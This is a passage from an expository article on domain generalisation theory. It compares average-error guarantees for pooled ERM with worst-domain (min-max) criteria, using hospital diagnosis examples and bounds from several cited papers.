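Suppose 20% of patients have symptoms that indicate malaria at some hospitals and influenza at others, and the rest are easy to diagnose. A predictor that gives the ambiguous patients the same diagnosis will be wrong about all of them at some hospitals. A set-valued predictor can return both diseases for these patients and one for everyone else, so doctors know which patients need a further test.

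The sets can still be too large if noise differs between domains. Suppose patients look the same on domains 1 and 2, but a single answer misses 40% of each condition on domain 1 and 5% on domain 2. To miss at most 10% on domain 1, the predictor has to return both labels for about 75% of patients. Because patients look the same on both domains, it also returns both labels for about 75% of patients on domain 2, where single answers would have met the 10% limit.

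Tsibulsky and colleagues' guarantee for unseen domains also requires more domains when there are more labels. For linear predictors and normally distributed inputs of the restricted kind described earlier, the number of domains required grows with the square of the number of labels, so 20 possible diseases instead of ten would require at least four times as many domains.

### The case for the average

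If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible over all domains, the natural measure is the average error, which Garg and colleagues define as the probability of a wrong answer on a random example from a random domain. They argue that learning is possible under this measure by using only the first example from each observed domain. These examples are independent draws from the mixture of all domains, so ordinary learning theory applies, however the domains are related.

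This argument ignores all but one example per domain, so it cannot show any benefit from larger samples. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, take all the examples into account. With n domains and m examples from each, they show that pooled ERM has an average error above the best in H by at most order

1/√(mn) + 1/√n

for a class of fixed complexity. Without the constants, 100 domains with 1,000 examples each give 0.003 + 0.1, so nearly all of the bound comes from the limited number of domains. The second term is consistent with Wang and colleagues' lower bound, in which the number of domains needed for an excess error of ε grows at least as fast as a power of 1/ε, even with a large sample from each domain.

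Gouk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. The second term arises because more records from the same hospital may add no information. If each hospital treats only one type of patient, all with the same diagnosis, a thousand records from one hospital are no more informative than a single record, so n hospitals provide only n useful examples.

The results cover three settings. In all of them, the probability of each label given the input is the same on every domain, a condition known as covariate shift.

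| Further condition on the domains | Excess average error of pooled ERM |
|---|---|
| None | Order 1/√(mn) + 1/√n |
| Any two domains are within distance σ of each other | Also at most order 1/√(mn), plus σ |
| No input is more than ρ times as common on one domain as on another | Order ρ/√(mn), plus (ρ − 1) times the training error |

In each setting, the lower bound for all algorithms scales similarly, though in the last setting this requires a class that can achieve a low training error. If pooled ERM makes no training errors in that setting, a large sample from a single domain is enough.

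*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) similarly concludes that, under some conditions, minimising the average empirical loss over the observed domains gives an error rate within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even if the learner does not know how far the new domain is from the observed ones. Like Gouk and colleagues, it offers this as an explanation for why specialised methods do not beat pooled ERM on DomainBed.

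### Why pooled ERM can be optimal and still fail

The example of hypotheses A and B is possible under covariate shift, even though it seems to conflict with these results. In that example, pooled ERM selects B, which fails on half of the domains. Suppose half of the hospitals treat only children and the other half only adults, and the right diagnosis depends on age and symptoms in the same way everywhere. B is always right about children and wrong about half of the adults, while A is wrong about 30% of each group.

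Pooled ERM selects B, which has the lowest average error in H, so its excess average error is zero, as the theory guarantees. B still has an error of 0.5 at every hospital for adults. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers excess average error rather than the error at each hospital.

An upper bound of the same order doesn't require the condition on labels. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, proves one for pooled ERM without it. In the later paper, assuming covariate shift mainly strengthens the lower bound, which then shows that even this easier class of problems leaves little room for improvement on average.

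The extra conditions on similarity, by contrast, limit the error on the worst domain. With ρ = 1.2, errors at different hospitals differ by a factor of at most 1.2, so if the average is 0.25, no hospital has an error above 0.30. If errors at different hospitals instead differ by at most 0.05, none exceeds the average by more than 0.05. Pooled ERM is then a reasonable choice even for someone who cares about the worst domain.

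Li and colleagues try to get a similar assurance without assuming similarity. If the average error is at most ē, they show that the error on a new domain is, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most

ē + √(ē(1 − γ)/γ).

With γ = 5%, this bound is at most 0.3 only if the average error ē is below 0.005. Markov's inequality gives a simpler bound, ē/γ, which is at most 0.3 when ē is at most 0.015. Markov's bound is smaller whenever the first bound is below 1.

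They conclude that a method that works well on average should also work well in the worst case, because their bound increases with ē. That holds for the bound, but not necessarily for the errors themselves. A has a higher average error than B but a lower largest error. An intermediate step in their argument does distinguish A from B, because it uses the variance of the error across domains, which is zero for A and 0.0625 for B.

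The 2026 conference result cannot remove the difficulty either. If the new hospital treats adults, any correct bound on the error of pooled ERM must be at least 0.5, although A has an error of 0.3 there.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) argues that pooled ERM can be inadequate even when the new domain is a mixture of the observed ones. It bounds the error on the new domain by the error on the observed domains plus a term for the distance between the new and observed domains, and notes that pooled ERM reduces only the first term. This is weak evidence by itself, because a method may have a low error without reducing every term of an upper bound. The example of children and adults shows the problem more directly, since a hospital that treats only adults is also a mixture of the observed hospitals.

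### What the largest error has in its favour

B's perfect record with children does not help a patient at a hospital for adults. A low average error may be good enough for a national health service, but it gives a single clinic little reason to trust the tool on its own patients.

The average error depends on how common each domain is in the training data. If a research network recruits mostly urban hospitals, a few rural ones barely affect the average, but any one of them can determine the largest error. Someone who prefers the average therefore has to justify the weight each domain gets, as well as the choice to average.

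Dwork and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that assumes new domains are mixtures or transformations of the observed ones, have bounded probability ratios, or share a causal structure. Data from the observed domains can rarely confirm that such a relation extends to new ones. The bound on the bad-domain rate does not assume such a relation, but it does require the observed domains to be independent draws from P.

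The strength of these arguments for min-max ERM depends on how much the worst domain benefits. Choosing A over B lowers the error on the worst domains from 0.50 to 0.30, which could make the tool usable there. Choosing f over g lowers it only from 0.42 to 0.40, and the tool performs poorly there either way.

The guarantee for unseen domains covers every hypothesis in H that does well enough on all the observed domains, so the learner does not have to choose f. If an error of 0.50 is acceptable and the margin is 0.05, then f and g both qualify and have the same bound on their bad-domain rate. The learner can therefore use the largest error to rule out unacceptable hypotheses, and choose among the rest by average error or regret.
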